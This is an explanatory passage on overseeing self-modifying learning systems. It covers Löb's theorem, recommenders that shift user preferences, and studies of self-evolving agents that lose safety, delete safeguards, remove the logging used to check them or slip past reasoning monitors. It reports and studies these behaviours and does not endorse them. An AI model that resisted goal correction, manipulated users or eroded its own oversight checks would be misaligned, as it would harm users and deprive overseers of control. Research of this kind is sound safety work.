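The hedonistic agent switches goals. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch goals or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because its edited self would have no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a weaker result for an agent that edits itself only for a strict gain.

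Keeping a goal is only desirable if the goal is right. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its goal over time, it has an incentive to stop that learning, because acting on a changed goal would serve its present goal less well. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its input, for example by hacking the chess program to report wins.

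This result is compatible with the capacity theorem, in which a system harms itself through edits that look useful, because the two results concern different kinds of system. A realistic agent starts with an optimal policy and takes the whole future into account, while the system Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe accepts any immediate gain on limited evidence. Present systems that edit their own code are much closer to the second kind.

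### Why a proof-based system has trouble trusting its successor

The Darwin Gödel Machine and YouTube's agents use tests to judge changes, so the statistical limits apply to them. Logic limits a system that accepts only changes it can prove to be good, such as the original Gödel machine.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Each agent acts only after proving that the action achieves its goal. An agent has little reason to build a successor whose every action it can foresee, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. To do so, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system *T*, the agent must use *T* to prove that whatever *T* proves is true.

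Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. For any statement φ, if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* already proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence *S*: "if *T* proves *S*, then φ". Suppose *T* proves *S*. *T* can check its own proofs, so it also proves "*T* proves *S*", and combining the two gives a proof of φ. This reasoning can be carried out inside *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves φ". By assumption, *T* also proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then φ". This is *S*, so *T* proves *S* and therefore φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". If *T* met the theorem's condition for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

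An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that *T*₀ proves only truths, *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₅ can approve a successor that uses *T*₄, but after five generations the successor can use only *T*₀. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this forced sequence of weaker systems the *Löbian obstacle*. Each generation can prove less than the one before, so the sequence is a poor basis for self-improvement.

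*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, or letting its successor prove theorems but not act. It also develops a system that can affirm that its theorems are *assertible*, which roughly means there are good grounds for asserting them, without affirming that they are true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and offers two alternatives that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests, without proof, that a reasoner might be able to trust itself if its conclusions always remain open to revision.

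Another approach is to replace proof with probability, since Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. If such an agent chooses its whole plan of action at once, and its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski et al. find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

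An agent that makes each decision separately has to trust its other decisions, but it can also fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its other choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, it expects $3.50 from red and $3 from green, so it chooses red and misses the best outcome. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that an agent won't rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it faces no such problems, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", then try to replace this with weaker assumptions.

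## Unwanted effects of recommenders with a fixed learning procedure

Bounds on regret and error describe how well a recommender predicts, but not how it affects the people it learns from. Engineers can know every formula in a fixed learning procedure without knowing how a year of recommendations will change what users watch, read or believe.

The difficulty comes from a feedback loop. A recommender chooses what people see, which changes what they do, and the record of their behavior becomes the next training data.

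### A recommender that changes its own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small simulation of this loop. It has ten types of user and ten types of news article. Each type of user has a loyalty score, which determines how often such users visit, and an interest score for each type of article. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, both scores change for the type of user who sees it:

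new loyalty = loyalty + 0.03 × interest in that type of article

new interest in that type of article = interest + 0.003

The program then rescales the user type's interests so that their squares add up to 1. The loyalty rule reflects people's tendency to return to a site that shows them what they like. The interest rule is a crude version of the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable after repeated exposure.

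Suppose there are only two topics, and a type of user starts with an interest of 0.6 in crime and 0.8 in sport. After 100 crime articles have appeared at the top of the page, these users' interests are about 0.76 in crime and 0.65 in sport. Under the simulation's rule for choosing articles, the share of their clicks that go to crime rises from 45% to 53%. A recommender's initially wrong prediction that these users preferred crime would therefore have become correct.

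Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, which happens when an algorithm's own predictions or actions change the data it receives. The algorithm can change people's interests, as here, or change who uses the service. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away and the remaining readers are easier to predict, accuracy goes up.

The shifts that a learning system causes in its own data can be desirable. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. But a news recommender is supposed to predict what its readers want, and it shouldn't improve its accuracy by making them more predictable.

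A learner has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve its measured performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't learn the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, memorising the test answers would improve any model's score, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. A recommender trained only to predict the next click may have a hidden incentive to change its users, because its training doesn't connect today's recommendation with an easier prediction next month.

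### Testing whether the incentive stays hidden

Krueger and colleagues designed two simple tasks, which they call unit tests, to find out when a learner discovers such an incentive. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average 0, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be 0 in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier.

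The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test, because cooperating means it has learned to change its future circumstances.

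With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop. After a set number of rounds, called the interval, it replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters, and randomly changed the step sizes. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests, even though each still had the same short-sighted objective.

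Suppose one learner happens to cooperate for ten rounds while another defects, and the outer loop compares their rewards in the tenth. The cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. The inner loop can't detect this advantage because it compares actions within a single round, where defecting is always better by 0.5. The outer loop can favour cooperation without a model of the future, by keeping the learners whose earlier behaviour has left them in a better position.

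Some learners cooperated even when the interval was one round, so the longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so cooperation and high rewards tend to occur together. If a cooperator switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and −0.5 in every round after that, and its low rewards soon make it a candidate for replacement by the outer loop.

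Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. When they used a different outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one round. This supports the time-horizon explanation.

To test the other explanation, they removed the outer loop and used *Q-learning*, which here keeps an average of the rewards each action has earned and usually picks the action with the higher average. Agents tend to repeat themselves, so the average for cooperation comes mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, and the average for defection from rounds that followed defection. Ten of 30 agents ended up cooperating most of the time, so a short-sighted objective doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour even without an outer loop. But this failure required a contrived start, with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and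 a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, every agent learned to defect.

### Adding the outer loop to the simulated recommender

In the news simulation, a small neural network learns by gradient descent to predict which article a user will choose. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 networks at a time, each with its own copy of the users. They ran 20 trials without the outer loop and 20 in which the loop replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps.

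The outer loop made accuracy rise faster. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and the interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience.

Among networks of equal accuracy, users changed less with the outer loop than without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Apparently only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive. The results also depend on the types of user being about equally common at the start of the simulation, and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

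In the unit tests, the outer loop adjusted the step size, so it rewrote a small part of the learning procedure. In the news simulation, it copied only parameters, and every network kept the same update rule, objective and step size. The extra change in users therefore came from a selection step that people had written in advance. Both versions of the recommender had a fixed, readable learning procedure, but the researchers had to run them to see how their effects on users differed.

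The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates improves the next round for the learner that replaces it, so cooperating no longer gives it an advantage in the outer loop. In the unit tests, context swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training, although in one case with ten learners and an interval of one round, about 20% of actions were still cooperative. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation.

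In the news simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change in users. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable there because the copies of the audience become increasingly different, so a network that has adapted to one may do badly with another.

A company that runs an A/B test also keeps the version that later performs better, and each version usually has the same users throughout the test. If one version changed its users' habits in a way that improved its results, those gains would count in its favor. But A/B tests usually compare only a few versions over days or weeks, and in the unit tests small populations and long intervals led to fewer failures.

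### Recommenders trained for long-term reward

Some recommenders don't need an outer loop to find this incentive because their objective already includes later rewards. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a short-sighted recommender with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. The simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage.

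The long-term recommender moved most users towards one such set of preferences. Short-sighted training reduced this problem but did not remove it.

Engagement alone can't reveal this change, because it measures recommendations by whatever preferences users have at the time. Carroll and colleagues therefore also valued the chosen items by the users' original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if they had received random recommendations. They then trained a recommender with all three values in its objective, weighted equally:

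| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The third recommender largely avoided this but had about 30% less engagement.

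A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also estimated them with a model trained on simulated viewing histories. For a long-term recommender whose three values truly totaled 3.36, the model estimated a total of 7.17. It still ranked that recommender well below one trained on all three values, so such a model might be good enough for choosing between recommenders even when it badly underestimates the harm.

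*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) looks for a strategy that appears more deliberate. A recommender *exploits user tampering* if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

In their simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users on the left or right become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing one from the other side. The recommender again uses Q-learning, but this time it takes future clicks into account.

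With a left-wing user, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to the same user, who was now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it showed them changed their preferences.

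This strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and seeing eight right-wing articles raises the left-wing rate to 60%. Showing those eight instead of left-wing articles loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks, but the 15 left-wing articles that follow bring in 15 × 0.2 = 3 extra. The gain is small, and in the experiment a much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for ten articles and then staying with the most successful one. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the tampering strategy.

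Kasirzadeh and Evans considered a remedy that scores recommendations by a model of the user's initial tastes. This would remove the reward for changing those tastes, but it would also give poor recommendations to someone who had developed an interest in politics independently. Carroll and colleagues tried to allow for such natural changes by using random recommendations as a comparison.

All these results come from simulations in which researchers decided how users respond. Carroll and colleagues designed theirs so that a long-term recommender would gain from changing users' preferences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing views polarise users. The experiments show what a learning procedure can do to people who respond in these ways, but not how often this happens on real services, many of which use shorter horizons. GenPage's reinforcement-learning variant, for instance, maximises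 the predicted reward of one page at a time.

### Field experiments on feed ranking

Outside researchers can rarely change a platform's learning procedure, but they can change which feed people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, some had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one.

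Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). For example, about 25% of those assigned to switch and 20% of those assigned to stay on the chronological feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party identification and *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, did not measurably change.

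Switching in the other direction had no detectable effect on these views (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.45). Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. Even in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5). People still follow the accounts they found through a recommender after it is turned off. This may be why an earlier study found no political effects when Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones.

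X had published source code for its platform a few months before the experiment, but nobody could have worked out these effects from the code alone. The experiment compared a whole recommender with a feed sorted by time, so it doesn't show whether a particular part of the learning procedure caused them. The cause could be the objective, the architecture, the learned parameters, the available posts or rules that X's staff had added. X could also have changed the algorithm during the study without the researchers knowing. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure, which could account for part of the asymmetry.

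*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the objective. The researchers used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. A control group kept the normal ranking, and five other groups had rankings that favoured, for example, constructive posts, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties.

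Across the five groups, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations, p < 0.01). There was no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

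The polarisation result would be weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had planned to test ten outcomes. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05 by luck. But other experiments found similar effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds on X for ten days. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts became about 2 points cooler towards the other party, and those who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer.

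One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested added articles from 95 news sources with a range of political views, and polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations among people who saw that ranking. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users become more partisan when they see more content from the other side. Established news sources may provoke people less than partisan ones, so the two kinds of content aren't equivalent, but the result shows how much the simulation depends on its assumption about users.

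The extension changed what the feed favoured, as YouTube's agents did when they edited the reward, but it worked on posts that each platform's recommender had already selected. That recommender still learned mostly from people outside the experiment, and people who wrote posts had no reason to write differently for a few thousand readers. Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, because people would adapt what they post, but they couldn't test this in their experiment.

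## Why a learner that rewrites its procedure is harder to oversee

Since a recommender with a fixed, readable learning procedure can surprise the people who built it, letting a system rewrite the procedure may not seem to make oversight much worse. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. People oversee a system by relying on what they learned about it earlier, from tests, documentation and proofs.
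2. When only the parameters change, part of this evidence still holds.
3. When the learning procedure changes as well, less of it holds.
4. Systems that rewrite themselves keep edits that score well, including edits that score well because of a fault in the measure.
5. Edits can arrive faster than people can review them.

### Evidence about an earlier version

The film-rating predictor's owners decide whether to keep running it based on its error on held-out ratings, which was measured with the vectors it had on the day of the test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue that relying on a past test is risky for a system that edits itself, because the test covers the system's behavior at the time and not what its edits will turn it into.

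Testing again after every change catches faults that show up quickly, but other problems take longer to detect. If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and YouTube's business measures take days or weeks to become visible. When a system changes every day, the people overseeing it therefore always rely partly on evidence about older versions.

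### What still holds when only the parameters change

Suppose the film-rating predictor trains on new ratings every night. By morning the last measurement of its error is out of date, and descriptions of what its vector entries represent may be too. But anyone who has read the code still knows which data it uses and which sum it lowers. Proofs about the update rule still apply, because they cover every possible sequence of ratings.

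The procedure's past record also remains a guide to what it will do next. If none of 300 nightly updates has raised the error by more than 0.01, the chance that tonight's update will do so is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. This figure comes from a standard rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of updates, and it assumes that tonight's ratings resemble the earlier ones.

Rules that work outside training, such as Netflix's rule about what a comedy row may contain, survive as well.

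An objection is that learners with fixed procedures also behave in ways nobody foresaw. In simulations, hidden incentives led recommenders to change their users, and nobody could have worked out the political effects of X's feed from its code. This makes the surviving evidence less useful, because it is mostly about how the model changes, and people often care more about how it affects users. A record also covers only what someone measured, so 300 uneventful nights are no evidence about polarisation if nobody was tracking it.

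Despite that objection, a learner with a fixed procedure is still easier to oversee. When engineers discover unexpected behavior, they can run the same procedure again with one thing changed, as Krueger and colleagues did when they added and removed an outer loop. If the procedure has changed several times since the problem began, the engineers first have to find out which version caused it.

### What a change of procedure voids

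Once an edit changes the update rule, the old documentation no longer describes the program, and proofs about the old rule may no longer apply. The learnability theorem, for example, holds only if there is a limit on all the model families that edits can reach. The count of uneventful nights also restarts from zero after each change, so it never exceeds one if the procedure changes every night.

In practice, engineers rightly carry over some of the old record. Lowering the step size from 0.1 to 0.09 is no reason to discard 300 nights of experience. But the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing the step size from 0.1 to 1 deletes only two characters, but it would make the predictor overshoot the top of the rating scale.

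Some edits don't affect current behaviour. If an edit sets the predictor's step size to zero, the vectors don't change, so the predictions stay the same and the system still passes every test of them. But it will no longer learn from new ratings, including those its owners add to correct a mistake.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin call the ability to keep learning from correction *teachability*. They describe a milder case in which an update rule has one weight for task reward and another for human correction. Successive edits shrink the second weight, so the system keeps improving at its task while the same amount of correction has less and less effect. To detect this, they suggest giving the system a fixed batch of corrections after its edits and measuring how much its behaviour changes, including on related cases outside the batch.

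Their experiment is only weak evidence that such a loss happens. They trained one simple classifier past a set limit, stopped another at the limit, and gave both the same corrections. Accuracy on held-out correction data rose by 0.44 percentage points for the first and 0.50 for the second, but both figures varied by more than 0.3 points. The experiment also changed only the amount of training.

If the outer loop stays fixed, people can build up a new track record, this time of the edits it makes. When the same search program has made 300 edits and none has done serious harm, the 301st is a reasonable risk, just as the 301st nightly update is. A self-referential system loses this record too, because the part that made the earlier edits may not be the part that makes the next one.

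### Edits that people can read

Rewriting makes inspection easier in one respect. A typical edit by YouTube's agents is about ten lines of code, whereas a night of training can change all 200 million of GenPage's parameters, which nobody can read. A reviewer can understand a code edit and reject it before it runs, or restore the old version later. *Self-Harness* (2026), which describes language-model agents that edit their own instructions and tools, presents recorded, testable and reversible changes as a model for this kind of engineering.

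This is a real advantage, and it applies even to edits that an agent wrote for reasons nobody knows. But a reviewer who understands an edit may still not know what the edited system will do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a language model. AFlow started with a single step that writes an answer and spent 20 rounds improving this arrangement on ordinary programming problems. The best arrangement it found generated three independent answers and then picked the best one.

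When the researchers tested that arrangement on requests for harmful code, the share it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share for which it produced what was requested rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to choose the more detailed answer, and working malicious code has more detail than a harmless imitation. The model they used, Qwen2.5-72B, had complied with more than half of the requests before the search, so its safeguard was already poor and the search made it worse. A reviewer could still have read every line of the new arrangement and approved it, because nothing in it looks dangerous.

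Undoing an edit can also take more than restoring the text. Correcting a faulty reward doesn't remove what a model already learned from it, so engineers also need an earlier copy of the parameters. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies agents whose code is repeatedly edited by language models, and finds that failures can pass from one generation to the next. Editing the initial version to remove a shared failure worked better than editing the version that had failed, though how much better depended on which model did the editing. Readable edits therefore help with correction mainly when people have kept the earlier versions.

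### How selection favours faulty edits

A system can accumulate faulty edits without any intent to cheat. Suppose 5% of proposed edits would raise the score by exploiting a fault in the measure. The selection rule accepts 90% of these, but only 10% of the rest, because real improvements are hard to find. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 45 exploits and 95 other edits, so exploits make up 32% of the edits it keeps.

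Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains were false in this way, and one of its variants removed the logging used to check for invented output. A more common problem may be that edits gradually weaken a property the measure doesn't cover. Researchers have mostly studied this in language-model agents, by letting an agent improve at ordinary tasks and then testing whether it still refuses harmful requests.

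Shao and colleagues named the problem *misevolution* and looked for it in four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow. They used AFlow's arrangement of steps to test workflow. For the model, they tested systems that write their own training tasks and then change their weights by practising on them. All of these systems did worse on safety tests afterwards. When the researchers followed two models through 200 steps of this training, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training at the end raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

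The largest change came from memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on real software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights did not change. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to 66.9%.

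An agent can also become unsafe suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it was connecting refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers had jumped, which a test at round 50 would not have predicted.

Later studies found similar declines with other models and methods. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families through 500 steps of self-training with two algorithms. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a decline even when agents learned only from harmless experience. Adding examples of refusals reduced the decline, but the agents then also refused acceptable requests.

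*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that save reusable skills, in 21 combinations of agent and method. Saving skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of them and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. An agent could save an unsafe step along with a useful routine from one successful attempt.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could change themselves with copies that couldn't. The agents worked as personal assistants with a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records, and ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.6 Luna. The self-changing agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, against 35.7% for the copies. They also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, against 0% for the copies.

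The zero is misleading because the researchers had searched for tests on which the unchanged copy behaved safely. Across all the tests they tried in that search, the self-changing agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged copies 833 times (24%). Even this gap is probably larger than is typical, since the researchers kept revising tests towards cases where only the self-changing agent failed.

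Some of the faults were easy to see once someone knew where to look. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if its user requested it. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harmful outputs that came from tools and skills, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was inside the tool.

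These studies are good evidence that improving a system on one measure can damage what that measure leaves out. They don't show that rewriting a learning procedure is worse than changing parameters. The agents that Shao and colleagues and Das and colleagues tested learned through fixed routines written by people. Self-training mainly changed weights, and safety still fell. To isolate the effect of an editable procedure, researchers would need to give two otherwise identical systems the same tasks and let only one revise how it learns.

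The claim that agents are more dangerous when they can edit the measure they are judged by rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, though the argument is strong. If agents can change the reward, losses from before and after the edit are no longer comparable. If they can change the selection rule, they can also remove the test that would have caught a bad reward. EURISKO's heuristic H59 didn't have to change the measure, because it could alter the records used to calculate its score.

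### Whether a fixed outside evaluator is enough

The natural remedy is to keep the evaluator where the system can't edit it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends this for the evaluator, audit logs and permission limits. A *harness* is the instructions, tools and rules around a language model. *Self-Harness* kept the language model, evaluator and benchmark fixed, and its agents improved in all nine model-benchmark combinations without doing worse on held-out tasks. But it acknowledges that the harness edits may still fit the faults of a particular benchmark.

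A fixed evaluator prevents the system from raising its score by changing the measure, but it doesn't fill gaps in the measure. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) found a subtler weakness that can remain even when the evaluator tests directly for harm.

In the study, an agent helped several users and had notes containing login details. Four overlapping safeguards kept it from using the wrong person's account. One labelled each note with its owner, and another required the agent to check a login against the requester's own. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, either of these two was enough to prevent the harm. If someone deletes one, the other still works, so the evaluator finds nothing wrong. But the system has lost its backup, and the next deletion may let the agent use the wrong account.

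The researchers tested different selection rules on proposed changes that each deleted one safeguard. A rule that accepted any harness with a better score on 40 tasks accepted 48% of the deletions, mostly because of noise, and five of its six runs ended without adequate protection. A rule that required a statistically significant improvement accepted 4%, and all six of its runs ended with adequate protection.

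Significance testing works less well when a safeguard makes the agent worse at its job. In a second environment, one safeguard told the agent to ask an owner before deleting anything, and the owner sometimes didn't reply. Removing it therefore raised task success. The probability that the significance test accepts such a deletion is roughly

Φ(gain × √*n*/σ − 1.645)

where *n* is the number of test tasks, σ is the spread of the differences between the old and new harness on each task, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose the deletion raises success by 10 percentage points and σ is 0.4. The test then accepts it about 30% of the time with 20 tasks, 47% with 40 and 86% with 120.

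A larger test, though usually more trustworthy, is better here at detecting how much the safeguard lowers success but still doesn't reveal its benefit, because other safeguards are in place. In the experiment, when the safeguard lowered success by 15 points, all six harnesses stayed protected in runs with 20 tasks per test, and none did in runs with 40.

Adding many tests for harm kept harnesses from becoming unsafe with DeepSeek, but most ended up one deletion away from being unsafe. The lost protection mattered when the researchers replaced DeepSeek with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model that followed the remaining safeguards less reliably. In one run, a rule that also rejected any edit causing new harm in its test batch had accepted three deletions. The resulting harness misused logins in 2.5% of cases with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

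So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, so their results show what selection rules would allow, not how often agents would propose such edits. They also tested an existing optimiser, GEPA, that wrote its own edits. GEPA left every safety rule word for word as it was, so a reviewer who checked only for changes to those rules would have found none. But two of its three final harnesses had gained a new instruction to log in with the stored details. With the weaker model, these two misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original.

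Two remedies did better than testing for harm alone. One puts the safety text where the agent can't edit it. The other accepts an edit only if the system stays safe when the researchers remove any one remaining safeguard. In the second environment, this check kept every run protected but lowered task success by 35 percentage points.

A fixed evaluator is therefore necessary but not enough. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) puts all its safeguards in parts the agent can't modify, but still recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

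### Whether people can keep up

The best evidence on review capacity comes from ordinary software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, each engineer completed. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month to 44.3. By then AI had written about 90% of them.

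| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but that was still about two-thirds more pull requests than before. The number with no human review at all grew roughly ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32%. The company kept up mainly by giving the work to AI reviewers, and later by approving some changes automatically.

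*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, though most of the code wasn't for learning systems. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor grew to 2.8 times its earlier level. If people had written the same number of comments about 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35%, so the decline may have happened because reviewers have a fixed amount of attention rather than because they became careless.

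Comments are an imperfect measure, because good code needs fewer of them. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most open-source pull requests written by people and AI together closed without an explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result, all of which the person could do without understanding it.

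Perhaps the best objection to this argument is that people already rewrite learning procedures without losing control of them. Netflix's engineers have replaced the architecture, objective and update rule of their recommender, and they can still test it, correct it and switch it off. The objection also has some support from the software company, where the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and neither did the other signs of poor quality that He and colleagues could measure.

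This shows that changing a learning procedure doesn't by itself end oversight, at least while the engineers who write the changes understand them. But the steady rate of reversals is less reassuring for learning systems than for ordinary software, because a bug in a billing program eventually produces a wrong bill, while a recommender trained on the wrong objective runs normally and produces plausible recommendations. At Tencent, agents added a loss that used the wrong labels, and the loss passed every check before anyone looked for a fault.

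If agents propose 100 edits a week and reviewers can properly examine 40, the company can limit the agents to 40. But that limit gives up much of the speed that made the agents attractive, so the last premise is about incentives. The researchers who built hyperagents expect the pressure to exceed such limits to grow. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports their warning that such systems could change faster than people can verify them.

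### The five abilities compared

The table applies the five parts of oversight to four kinds of system. The film-rating predictor has a fixed procedure, and DiscoRL had a fixed outer loop while it learned its update rule. Agents edit the procedure of YouTube's recommender, and hyperagents are self-referential. "Evidence" means that an experiment or a record from a real system, sometimes only a small one, supports the entry. "Argument" means that the entry follows from how such systems work.

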